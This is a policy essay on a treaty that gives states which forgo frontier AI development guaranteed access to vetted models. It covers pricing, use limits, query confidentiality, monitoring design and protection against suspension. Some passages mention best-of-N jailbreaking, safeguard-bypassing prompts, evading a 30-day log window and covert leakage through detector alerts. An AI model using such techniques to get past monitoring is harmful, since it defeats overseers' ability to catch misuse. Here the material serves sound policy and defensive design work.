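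A purchase contract needs the company's consent but gives it a reliable income. The supplier state or the common fund could agree to pay for a minimum quantity whether or not the parties used it, which is known as take-or-pay. SemiAnalysis describes Nvidia making such commitments to smaller cloud companies to help them finance data centres. The price should follow the market, since a buyer who locked in SpaceX's small-cluster rent just before the November cut would have paid at least a quarter more than new customers. The contract should also require delivery, because a supplier that owes only damages may find it cheaper to pay them and sell the capacity elsewhere.

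Subsidy is the weakest of these tools. A payment for each token served makes the parties more attractive customers, but another buyer can always offer more. Subsidy works well when suppliers have spare capacity and want the business anyway. A supplier state should make the duty to provide access a condition of suppliers' licences and set the payment by contract, with both in place before any restraint begins.

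### Specimen wording

The numbers are suggestions, and "capacity" means all the computing a supplier uses to run general-purpose models, for customers or for itself.

1. Each supplier state shall ensure that its suppliers reserve 10 percent of their capacity for the restraining parties, in proportion to population, and a further 2 percent for parties that have closed measured computing capacity.
2. A supplier may use idle reserved capacity for other customers if it can return it within five minutes. In a shortage it shall limit its other customers first.
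3. A party may use its share on any vetted model the supplier offers, and may transfer unused capacity to another restraining party, but shall not otherwise resell it.
4. The technical body shall measure each year how many tasks in the public-service basket a party's share can complete. If the number falls below half the number at entry into force, the 10 percent share shall rise as far as needed to restore that half, but not above 15 percent.
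5. The first half of each party's share is free of charge. For the rest, the party shall pay the supplier's list price multiplied by an income factor, which rises evenly from 0.1 at an average income of $1,000 to 1 at $20,000.
6. The price under paragraph 5 shall not exceed the lowest price that any customer has paid the supplier for comparable use in the past 90 days, or the public list price of any model in a supplier state with an equal or higher capability score. The technical body shall update these limits every quarter.
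7. A common fund shall pay suppliers the difference between what the parties pay and the audited cost of service plus 5 percent, excluding the cost of training. The Annex sets each state's contribution.
8. Before any party's restraint begins, each supplier state shall make compliance with this article a condition of selling frontier models in its territory. It remains responsible if a supplier fails to comply.

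If the three invented parties used the basic share on Opus 5.5, they would together pay about $760 million a year, and the fund would need about $2.9 billion. Paragraph 6 would lower what the parties paid as cheaper models appeared. But the fund's costs would fall only if the parties switched to those models or suppliers cut their running costs, so the fund should be allowed to pay for a party's switch to a new model.

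## Limiting use and keeping queries confidential

A supplier state that reserves capacity for foreign governments will probably ask that users not develop weapons with the model, attack other people's computers, or monitor and silence their own population, and that the governments not pass their access to third states. The supplier has to inspect queries to enforce these limits. That worries the state that agreed to restraint, because inspection also lets a foreign company read its finance ministry's drafts.

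### What suppliers forbid today

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban malicious cyber activity and the development, procurement or use of weapons, including conventional ones. A government needs the company's approval for any national security, law enforcement or intelligence use. Customers may not automate decisions that seriously affect people in areas such as migration or essential government services without human review. A party that wanted a model to settle benefit claims would have to have officials review its decisions.

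Anthropic can adjust its rules for selected governments. In late 2025, its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* page gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what it may allow. The bans on disinformation, weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations still apply. When deciding, the company considers an agency's legal powers and how much independent and democratic oversight it has. *Updating our Usage Policy* adds that the ban on finding content for a government to censor applies in every country Anthropic serves.

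A government can lose service under a supplier's terms without breaking them. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI gives priority to partners that share its values, warns that some US allies may not qualify, and keeps the right to narrow or end a partnership. The company could then refuse to serve the border police of a monarchy that had closed its AI laboratory under a treaty. It also announced its latest usage policies only 30 days before they took effect. The treaty should therefore entitle every party to civilian use and put the limits on use in an annex that suppliers can't change alone.

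### The nuclear wording

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, sets the conditions for American nuclear cooperation. The receiving government must guarantee that it will not use what it gets for a nuclear explosive, for research on one, or for "any other military purpose". It may not transfer material beyond its control without American consent. If a receiving state without nuclear weapons detonates a nuclear explosive, the United States can demand the material and equipment back. The receiver must accept safeguards for as long as it has the material, even after the agreement ends.

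An undefined promise of peaceful use failed in India. Canada supplied the CIRUS research reactor, the United States supplied heavy water for it, and India promised to use both peacefully. According to the National Security Archive, India insisted that peaceful purposes could include explosives. In 1970 the United States rejected this reading in writing, and India disagreed. Four years later India detonated a device made with plutonium from the reactor and called the explosion peaceful. According to Carnegie Endowment (2006), Canada then ended all nuclear cooperation, and India now admits it was testing a weapon design.

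The later US agreement with India, reprinted in Outlook India's *123 Agreement*, is more specific. It explicitly excludes research on explosive devices and lists activities that don't count as military, such as supplying a base from the ordinary power grid and making medical isotopes for a military hospital. An AI clause needs a similar list, because armies also run payrolls and vaccinate people. It could read, "Medical care, payroll and disaster relief are not military uses, whichever agency carries them out."

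An AI treaty should restrict retransfer more narrowly than Section 123, which covers plutonium that a receiver produces in a supplied reactor as well as the original fuel. If the treaty likewise covered everything a model produced, a health ministry would need consent to send a translated leaflet abroad. The treaty would only need to control access to the model and outputs that are dangerous on their own, such as working attack code. OpenAI's policies make a usable distinction between businesses that let third parties use its models directly, which need approval, and those that only build a model into their own products, which do not.

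Case-by-case consent can also be slow. In the 1980s the United States proposed to give Japan advance approval for reprocessing and some retransfers. Congress's audit office, GAO (1988), found that the proposed agreement did not meet section 123's requirements for consent, although the agreement took effect that year. An access treaty could avoid this dispute by listing approved recipients, such as a regional health agency, from the start.

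### Who decides that a use was military

At present the company decides whether a customer has misused its model, and OpenAI, for example, hears appeals against its own decisions. A state that has given up its own models should not have to accept that, and would hardly be better off if the supplier state decided. A standing panel could decide instead, with one member chosen by the supplier states, one by the restraining parties and a chair acceptable to both. The supplier state would have to prove any misuse it alleged.

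The panel would still need a workable test. OpenAI reasonably refuses to draw a fixed line between offence and defence, because the same capability can serve either. An engineer looking for flaws in power-grid software does the same work as an attacker until one of them uses the result. The treaty should rely on facts that an outsider can check, such as who the user was, whose system the work touched and whether its owner had agreed. For example, the panel could apply the rule "No user shall test or enter a computer system without its owner's written consent" without judging anyone's intentions.

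Limits on repressive uses are hard to negotiate because some governments whose restraint matters already monitor their populations closely, and a broad human rights condition might keep them out. Without any condition, the treaty would force companies to serve uses that their own policies forbid. Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, for instance, restricts surveillance, tracking and profiling by law enforcement. A narrow ban on using a vetted model for mass surveillance, censorship or the profiling of peaceful critics would keep the supplier from assisting the worst abuses and leave the government's other conduct to other treaties.

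The nuclear agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 is similarly narrow. It adds short-notice inspections, but only at sites where the two countries cooperate. Arms Control Association (2026) objects that inspectors could miss secret work elsewhere. The same objection would be serious for a promise not to train frontier models, so inspectors checking that promise need to find a party's chips wherever they are. The objection is weaker for use limits, because a supplier only needs to know what people do with its own model. The Saudi deal also comes with two confidential side letters. An access treaty should forbid such letters, because they would keep parties from knowing whether others had won looser limits.

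### Whether the limits bind the supplier state

The American military has much looser terms than these. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a contract that allows "all lawful purposes", a phrase The Decoder criticises as too broad. The contract rules out deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans but has no matching protection for people in other countries. Section 123 is also one-sided, since the receiving state gives all the guarantees.

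A restraining party that asked the United States to give up military AI would probably end the negotiations. It would have a better chance of securing a rule about the service it receives: "No supplier state shall use its position as supplier, or anything it learns from that position, to gather intelligence on a restraining party or influence its decisions." To help keep this rule stable, the treaty could follow the Pentagon contract, which OpenAI says refers to the surveillance and weapons laws as they stood at signature, so that later changes in the law would not loosen the limits.

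### What a state reveals by asking

Officials give an AI model whole documents and explain what they want to achieve, which reveals more than the few words they would type into a search engine. An intelligence agency that asks for translations of one port's harbour records reveals its interest in that port. A cyber agency that has a model scan hospital software produces a list of unrepaired flaws that would be equally useful to an attacker. A benefits office sends claimants' names, illnesses and incomes.

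Patterns of queries reveal things that no single query does. If a central bank's accounts send questions about exchange rates all weekend, an observer can guess that a devaluation is coming without reading the answers. Ren Ito, a former Japanese diplomat and co-founder of the AI company Sakana AI, argues in *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US* (2026) that a country also loses political autonomy if it depends on outsiders to analyse its defence intelligence or public health risks. Even a supplier that kept every secret would influence how the government understood its own information.

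The logs could also help a supplier state check whether the recipient is keeping its promise of restraint. A series of questions about how to coordinate 10,000 chips would be a good clue that someone was planning a forbidden training run. The treaty should state whether inspectors may use queries as evidence of violations. If it doesn't, the supplier state will be tempted to monitor every official's account for them, and officials will stop asking candid questions.

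### One query, from the ministry to the model

Suppose a trade official asks an AI model how far the tariff on imported rice could fall before half the country's mills closed. The answer would be close to the lowest tariff the government would accept in trade talks. The table shows what happens to that question when the government buys ordinary API access.

| Stage | What someone could read there | Who could read it or have to hand it over |
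|---|---|---|
| Ministry computer | The question and attached files | Officials, intruders, the party's own courts |
| Software contractor, if any | The same | The contractor and its home government |
| Internet cables | Sender, time and size; the text travels encrypted | Intelligence services along the route |
| Cloud company's entry point | The full text, once decrypted | The cloud company, its government, a court |
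| Safety screening | Question and answer | The supplier, its government, a court |
| Chips running the model | Question and answer, in memory | Whoever administers the machines |
| Outside tools, such as web search | The search terms | The tool's owner and its government |
| Stored log | Question and answer, until deletion | Approved reviewers, a court, the supplier's government |

Encrypting queries in transit does not fully hide what they are about. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers described Whisper Leak, an attack that can often identify the topic of a conversation from the size and timing of the encrypted packets. Several suppliers responded by adding random padding to their answers.

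The supplier's query logs are the easiest records for a court to reach. In May 2025, a US judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September. It did not affect API customers with zero data retention, an arrangement in which the supplier discards prompts and answers after processing them. A foreign ministry without that arrangement could have had its drafts preserved even though it had no part in the case.

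### American and Chinese powers to obtain data

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American communications and cloud providers to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Prosecutors generally need a judge's warrant for the contents of messages, based on probable cause that a crime occurred. The warrant requirement makes the Act a poor tool for general spying, but a server in the party's own capital does not shield data from the Act if an American company controls it. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French approval. He added that no such case had arisen.

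Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is a bigger concern for a trade ministry. It lets the government target foreigners outside the United States to obtain foreign intelligence, without suspecting a crime. Foreign intelligence includes information about another state's defence or foreign affairs, and the rice question would easily fit that definition. The government can also compel American providers to help in secret. A special court approves the categories and procedures once a year, but not each target. There were nearly 292,000 targets in 2024, and that year Congress also widened the range of companies that have to assist.

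In China, the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, they must cooperate when police or state security bodies collect data for national security or criminal investigations. The same law forbids them to give data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without official approval. China has no counterpart to the FISA court and publishes no count of targets, so outsiders know even less about how often the authorities use these powers. A party can avoid them by running a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, so that no query has to leave the country.

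Congress has renewed section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act for a few years at a time, and the 2024 renewal ran only to April 2026. A clause promising not to spy on queries should therefore cover any compelled or covert access rather than name one law. The supplier state has to make the promise, because a company cannot promise to disobey a lawful secret order. Governments will resist making it, and a party could rarely prove a breach. Technical protection is worth paying for partly because it doesn't depend on this promise.

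### Non-retention promises and local storage

The simplest remedy is a contract in which the supplier agrees not to keep queries. This protects against later leaks, curious employees and court orders for old records, but not against a secret order to copy queries as they arrive. OpenAI's *Business terms* also let the company use customer content as necessary to comply with the law. Even with zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child abuse material, because American law requires it to report them.

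Such a contract may not last either. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* explains that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, introduced in June 2026, overrode customers' existing zero-retention agreements, with no way to opt out. Customers could keep their old terms only by staying with older models. A treaty party would need the old terms to apply to new models as well.

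Storing the logs in the party's territory costs little. The 100-million-person party from the earlier examples would receive 5 trillion tokens a month. At about four bytes a token, a complete record of a month's tokens would take about 20 terabytes and cost around $500 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices, before charges for reading and moving it. If the party alone holds the encryption keys, the cloud company can't surrender readable logs. But the model needs the plain text of a query to answer it, so local storage doesn't protect queries while they are being processed.

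A data embassy is a set of servers that one state keeps in another under immunities like those of an embassy. Estonia agreed with Luxembourg in 2017 to set one up there for backup copies of its national registers. In 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign governments and companies run data centres there under foreign law. A state that accepts restraint could place its logs, or even the machines that answer its queries, in a data embassy inside the supplier state, where local police could not enter and local courts could not order a seizure.

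For most parties, a data embassy makes sense for little except backing up logs. Its immunity would cover the site but not the supplier's engineers, who would still have to obey their own government. The host would also control the power and the cables, and few suppliers would leave a copy of their weights in a building they could not enter. The party would need rented space, guards and a separate agreement with each host.

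### Licensed hosting, sealed hardware and encrypted computation

Licensed hosting brings most of the stages in the table under the party's own law, but it costs far more than local storage. The choice of operator matters as much as the location. If an American cloud company's subsidiary runs the site, the parent company may have enough control for the CLOUD Act to apply. A local operator avoids that, although the supplier's software updates could still carry data out if nobody checked them.

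Confidential computing further limits who can read a query. The chip encrypts the data in its memory and produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of which software it is running. The ministry's computer checks the attestation, then encrypts the query so that only that software can decrypt it. An administrator can switch the machine off but should not be able to read what it is processing.

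In 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich measured a 4 to 8 percent loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100 chips. That loss would add $7 million to $15 million a year to the roughly $173 million it costs to run the example party's quota. The tests used much smaller models than a frontier service runs, so the real cost could be higher.

Sealed hardware has known weaknesses. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and used them to forge attestations, which also undermined the protection on Nvidia's chips. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protection. Because the attack requires physical access to the server, sealed hardware works well against a remote hacker or a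 curious employee but much less well against the owner of the building, which under API access is the supplier or its cloud company. Cameras and surprise visits by treaty inspectors would have to guard against tampering by the owner.

With fully homomorphic encryption, the ministry would not have to trust the building where the model runs. The supplier computes on the encrypted question without ever decrypting it, and only the ministry can read the answer. A secret order to the supplier would produce only encrypted text. But the method is slow. A system presented in 2025 took about ten minutes on one chip to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a 2018 language model with 110 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, a trillion-weight model would need about two months for the same short passage. Using more chips would shorten the wait but would not reduce the total cost. The supplier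 also could not screen for misuse, because the result of any check would be encrypted too.

### The 30-day rule and what replaced it

Anthropic keeps queries because some misuse cannot be detected from a single query. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. State espionage and extortion campaigns also show up only across many requests. From 9 June 2026, the company therefore kept all prompts to its most capable models, and the models' answers, for 30 days.

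Under the rule, employees could read a conversation only if the system had flagged it for serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations with tools that blocked copying, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law required keeping it longer. The legal exception matters most to a foreign government, because its data could be kept under another country's law.

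Monitoring does find abuse. Dataconomy's *OpenAI report reveals it scans chats to stop spies and criminals* (2025) describes how OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks that were misusing its models, using automated systems and human reviewers. The number it missed is unknown, and the figure doesn't show how many it would have caught without stored logs. The case for keeping logs for exactly 30 days is weak. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic argues for storage over "a meaningful period of time" but not for that number. An attacker who sent one part of a plan every 31 days would never have two parts in the log at once.

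Anthropic expected its data retention rule to be unpopular, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, and many regulated businesses found they couldn't use the new models. Within three months both big American suppliers had announced alternatives.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing on 19 August. The system runs automated checks for patterns across related requests, while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's keys. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. The customer sees the full alert and can share the text if it wants to appeal.

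Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), published on 1 September, describes a system in which the customer keeps the logs in its own cloud account under its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a moving window of traffic for signs of cyber or biological weapons work and stolen passwords, and send what they find to the customer, whose staff investigate. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

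Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists a default minimum retention period of 30 days for every Fable and Mythos model from version 5 to 5.2. Eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention while they wait for the new system, but Anthropic can withdraw that option.

Anthropic's design alerts the customer, which suits a bank that wants to know if an employee or a thief is misusing its account. It would fail in a treaty if the government itself were the wrongdoer. If a defence ministry used its quota to design missiles, the alert would go to its own government, which could ignore it. Anthropic would still have its real-time filters, but a multi-step plan is meant to get past those. OpenAI's design informs the supplier, which would reveal to a foreign company that something in the ministry looked suspicious. A treaty could have alerts go to a neutral body first.

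### Screening inside sealed hardware

In this arrangement, the detector runs on the same sealed machine as the model, and only its alerts leave the machine. Tetali of OpenAI argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such systems can give stronger guarantees than a written policy. He also lists unsolved problems, including whom to trust, how to handle appeals and incidents, and how to update the software.

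Updates to the detector are probably the worst of these problems for a treaty, because whoever writes the detector decides what it looks for. A supplier under a secret order could add a topic such as rice tariffs to the detector's list, and the hardware would report every matching query. A neutral body therefore has to examine each version before the machines will accept it. Since a new kind of attack may need a response the same day, the supplier could run an unexamined emergency version for up to a week, provided the body keeps a copy and inspects it afterwards.

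Alerts can also leak information even if they contain no text. If the detector has 20 categories and five levels of severity, there are 100 possible alerts, so each one can carry between six and seven bits. A detector rigged to leak data could send out about 4,600 characters a month, roughly two pages, through 5,600 false alerts. The treaty can reduce this leakage by capping the number of alerts and releasing all but the most urgent in batches at fixed times.

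### A neutral reviewer, and logs that open only for cause

The treaty already needs a technical body for testing, and that body could also employ reviewers. Its staff would need immunity from the courts of the state where they work, or a judge could order them to hand over what they had read. The party should be able to reject reviewers of particular nationalities, as states can with nuclear inspectors.

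The reviewers' workload depends almost entirely on the rate of false alarms. At 9,000 tokens a request, the example party would send about 556 million requests a month. If the detector wrongly flagged one in 100,000, reviewers would receive about 5,600 alerts a month. At 15 minutes each, that is full-time work for nine people. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, the body would need almost 900 people for one party, which would be too expensive. The treaty should set a maximum rate of false alarms and suspend any category that exceeds it.

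Reviewing most alerts will require reading the underlying text, but the logs can stay encrypted until someone shows cause. The sealed machine would encrypt each record before storing it in the party's territory. The party, the supplier and the neutral body would each hold one share of the key, and any two of them could open a record. Each share is a point on a line, and the key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. Two points determine the line, but a single point is compatible with every possible key. The party and the neutral body could open a record for an appeal, and the supplier and the neutral body could open one if the party refused to cooperate. If a court in the supplier state seized the supplier's share, it could not decrypt any records with that share alone.

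The party could still delete an embarrassing record. To prevent this, the machine would send the body a fingerprint of each record, a short code calculated from the text plus a random number. The code reveals nothing about the text, but the body could use it to detect a missing or altered record. The clause might read: "The neutral body may open a record only to investigate a described alert, shall open no more than the alert requires, and shall inform the party within 30 days." Suppliers will object that a committee would decide too slowly to respond to some attacks. A duty officer could therefore approve urgent openings, subject to review by the full panel within three days.

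Two of the three holders could collude, and a party that distrusts the neutral body will distrust this scheme. But the party would still be far less exposed than it was under the 30-day rule, because no single company or government could read the log.

The level of monitoring should depend on the query. Cyber defenders who get a model with some safeguards removed should accept the closest monitoring, since their queries are the most dangerous to leave unread. Automated screening is enough for schools and clinics. Diplomats and intelligence analysts should do their most secret work on the party's local backup model, which needs no monitoring because it is safe enough to publish. The trade official would get a somewhat worse estimate of the rice tariff from this model, but the question would stay inside the ministry.

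## Protecting parties against suspension and cut-off

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide. The US Commerce Department had ordered the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot. The controls lasted 18 days. Foreign customers had no treaty right to the models, so they could do little except wait.

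### The suspension of June 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern time | The order arrives, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress from both parties question the order |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sues the government |
| 26 June | A second letter lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 |
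| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) settles the main dates, which later accounts report differently. For example, the German Marshall Fund dates the partial return of Mythos 5 to 30 June, but the government approved it on 26 June.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice" and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

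Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a rule about exports that could reach military intelligence users in certain countries. According to Freifeld, the letter cited an unacceptable risk that such users in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain the models. But the order covered foreigners from every country, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

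It is also doubtful that using a model over a network counts as an export. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The department could argue that distillation lets a user extract the technology. Harvard Law Review answers that engineers can also reverse-engineer a finished program's source code, yet the rules don't treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that Legion dropped its case once access returned, so no court settled the question.

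The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said officials had first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model and that it had refused. Anthropic's later tests support its view of the weakness, though they don't show whether it responded properly to the warning. Foreign users lost the service before anyone had resolved either point.

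DW reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks some harmless coding requests, which then go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Customers therefore got back a slightly worse service, and they had no part in negotiating the terms.

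In its letter of 30 June, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, the department reserved the right to reimpose controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS told Congress in July that the June letter had not needed review by other departments, and that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit models. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that a bill to give BIS clearer authority over remote access was still before Congress at the end of July.

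The government may not need an order to restrict access. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after officials asked it to. By September Lutnick was satisfied with Anthropic too, telling Axios, "They've done what we asked."

### Dependence after restraint

A company that lost access to Fable 5 in June could switch to another developer, but a state that has closed its laboratories under a treaty has fewer options, and the supplier state knows it. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one side makes a commitment that is hard to reverse and the other can then demand better terms.

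Suppose vetted models save a party $2 billion a year and cost it $200 million. If the party still had its own laboratory, that laboratory's models would save $1.4 billion and cost $500 million, a net gain of $900 million. The supplier could then raise its price to $1.1 billion before the party did better by leaving. With the laboratory closed, the party's best alternative is an open-weight model with a net gain of, say, $300 million, so the supplier can charge up to $1.7 billion, which is $600 million a year more.

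A price rule in the treaty would stop the supplier from charging more. But the supplier state could still threaten to suspend access unless a party changed its vote at the United Nations or granted a mining licence. It would not have to carry out the threat, and outsiders might never hear of it.

The supplier's advantage grows with time. A month after the laboratory closes, most of its engineers are still in the country, but three years later they have other jobs and their knowledge is out of date. Even if the party could rehire them, by Finke's figures the fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre takes a year to build.

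Anything that makes it easier for the party to leave reduces what the supplier can demand. In the example, a backup that raised the net value of the party's alternative by $100 million would lower the highest price the supplier could charge by the same amount. A backup can therefore be worth paying for even if the party never uses it.

### What nuclear fuel buyers got

Countries that import reactor fuel have long feared a similar cut-off. In 2007 the IAEA's director general suggested three levels of protection: first the ordinary market, then backup pledges from suppliers and their governments, and finally a reserve of low-enriched uranium, which is used to make reactor fuel.

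The IAEA's own reserve is at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. It holds 90 tonnes, delivered in late 2019, which is typically enough to fill the core of one 1,000-megawatt reactor or reload it three times, according to the IAEA's *Fully stocked and operational*. Two countries that lost their suppliers in the same year could quickly exhaust it.

A country that wants to draw on the bank has to meet five conditions, which the IAEA lists:

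- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant;
- the country cannot get the uranium on the market, from another state or by any other means;
- the IAEA's latest report found no diversion of the country's declared nuclear material;
- the IAEA's Board of Governors is not considering any safeguards issue in the country;
- the country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which would cover the new uranium.

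The director general decides whether a request meets these conditions. The country then pays the full cost of restocking the bank, so it gets a secure supply but no discount.

The fuel bank is meant for countries that suppliers cut off for political reasons, as GPS Daily's *UN atomic watchdog approves nuclear fuel assurance proposal* explains. None of the five conditions concerns the buyer's foreign policy, though they don't expressly forbid the director general from refusing a request on political grounds. The fourth condition is the most open to abuse, because governments on the Board could presumably delay a request by raising a safeguards issue.

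No country is publicly known to have drawn on the IAEA fuel bank. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* quotes an IAEA memo that describes the bank as "designed to be used rarely", so the lack of customers doesn't mean it has failed. But nobody has tested whether the uranium would leave Kazakhstan in a crisis. The country has no ocean port, and the IAEA needed a transit agreement with Russia.

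Russia has a separate reserve of 120 tonnes of uranium at Angarsk in Siberia, which the IAEA can supply at the market price. It covers disruptions "unrelated to technical or commercial considerations", the closest these schemes come to a guarantee against political cut-off. However, the reserve is on a supplier state's territory, so it would be of little help to a country in a dispute with Russia.

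The United Kingdom proposed a backup pledge in place of a stockpile. The supplier state, the recipient and the IAEA all sign the model agreement in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011). The supplier state promises not to revoke or suspend an export licence unless its international obligations or its "published export licensing standards" require it to. If the IAEA can't confirm that the recipient still qualifies, the licence stops until it can.

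This pledge is a good starting point for an access clause because it limits the grounds for suspension and has an outside body confirm eligibility. But the supplier state can rewrite its own published standards. Those standards may also permit private action. Lutnick's letter was private, but it relied on published regulations that let BIS impose a licence requirement by private letter. The United States could therefore probably have argued that a similar pledge allowed the June order.

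The British pledge also lasts up to three years, but several of the recipient's duties continue after it expires. Disputes go to consultation or negotiation unless the parties agree on something stronger. A state that had accepted lasting restraint would need stronger protection.

### Why many states kept the right to enrich

Early fuel bank proposals would have required recipients to give up enriching uranium. Horner reports that many developing countries objected, and the IAEA removed the condition. Its 2010 plan states that the right to receive uranium from the bank "shall not require giving up" a national fuel cycle.

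Even so, suspicion remained. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa voted against the Russian reserve in 2009 and abstained a year later on the IAEA bank, which the Board approved by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. Some of the change in the vote came from better lobbying and new Board members.

The refusal was reasonable, because one reactor load at full price, available only after everything else had failed, is poor compensation for permanently giving up a national industry. The final offer didn't require states to give up that industry, so we can't tell from the bank whether a stronger guarantee would have persuaded any of them to do so.

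An access clause requires states to show restraint, a condition the fuel bank dropped, so it has to protect them better against suspension and cut-off. That protection also has to work faster. A reactor that has just refuelled can run for a year or more, which leaves time to apply for uranium, but a ministry that loses API access has no reserve to use while it waits.

### Grounds, notice and an independent finding

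The treaty should contain a short, complete list of reasons for suspension. The list should include a serious danger in the model, a proven breach by the party, and armed conflict between the party and the supplier state, but not a quarrel between a government and its own company. Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon when the June order arrived, and a foreign hospital should not lose its service over one like it. The ban on other suspensions should cover informal requests and deliberate slowdowns as well as orders.

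If a supplier state suspends a party's access because the model is dangerous, it should have to suspend its own comparable users too. The June order did not forbid Americans to use Fable 5. Anthropic shut them out only because it could not separate them from everyone else. A flaw that helps a foreign criminal attack a bank helps an American criminal equally well. A supplier state may reasonably fear foreign intelligence services more than domestic criminals, but it should need evidence before it treats a party that has accepted inspections as such a threat.

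Advance notice of a dangerous flaw could help attackers, so written reasons can follow within a day of the suspension. They should answer the questions that four members of Congress asked in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), because a foreign government would need the same answers. The members asked what evidence the department had, whether other available models had the same capability, whether officials had given the developer a chance to fix the problem, what would restore access, and who would decide.

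An alleged breach is less urgent, so the party could have 60 days to respond or correct it. That time would also help it prepare for losing access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace every tool that called the suspended models, directly or through another product, and to check that any substitute met their own rules. A national tax office could easily need weeks to do this.

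The supplier state should not make the final decision on whether a model is dangerous. In June the department that issued the order also housed the government's model testers. The treaty's technical body could have seven days to confirm a danger, and the suspension would lapse if the body did not do so. It could compare the model with others, as Anthropic did when it found that the reported danger was not unique to Fable 5. If an independent body had reached the same conclusion by 19 June, access would have returned 11 days before the government lifted the controls.

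Supplier states will object to showing secret intelligence to an international body. A few examiners cleared by both sides could read it at a secure site instead. If the supplier state refused even this limited review, its suspension would lapse on schedule.

### Minimum service and a second supplier

Anthropic's other models stayed online in June, so customers who could move to Opus 4.8 lost some capability but still had a model to use. A treaty can give parties a right to this kind of fallback. When a supplier suspends one model, the party should immediately get the same amount of access to the best vetted model that the danger doesn't affect. The party's agencies should test their software on that fallback model before they need it.

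When a party is accused of a breach, at least its hospitals, emergency services, benefit payments and defence of public networks should keep their access until the panel has ruled. If the panel finds a breach, these services could keep access for another 90 days, because the people who rely on them are not responsible for it. A longer period would weaken the deterrent against cheating too much.

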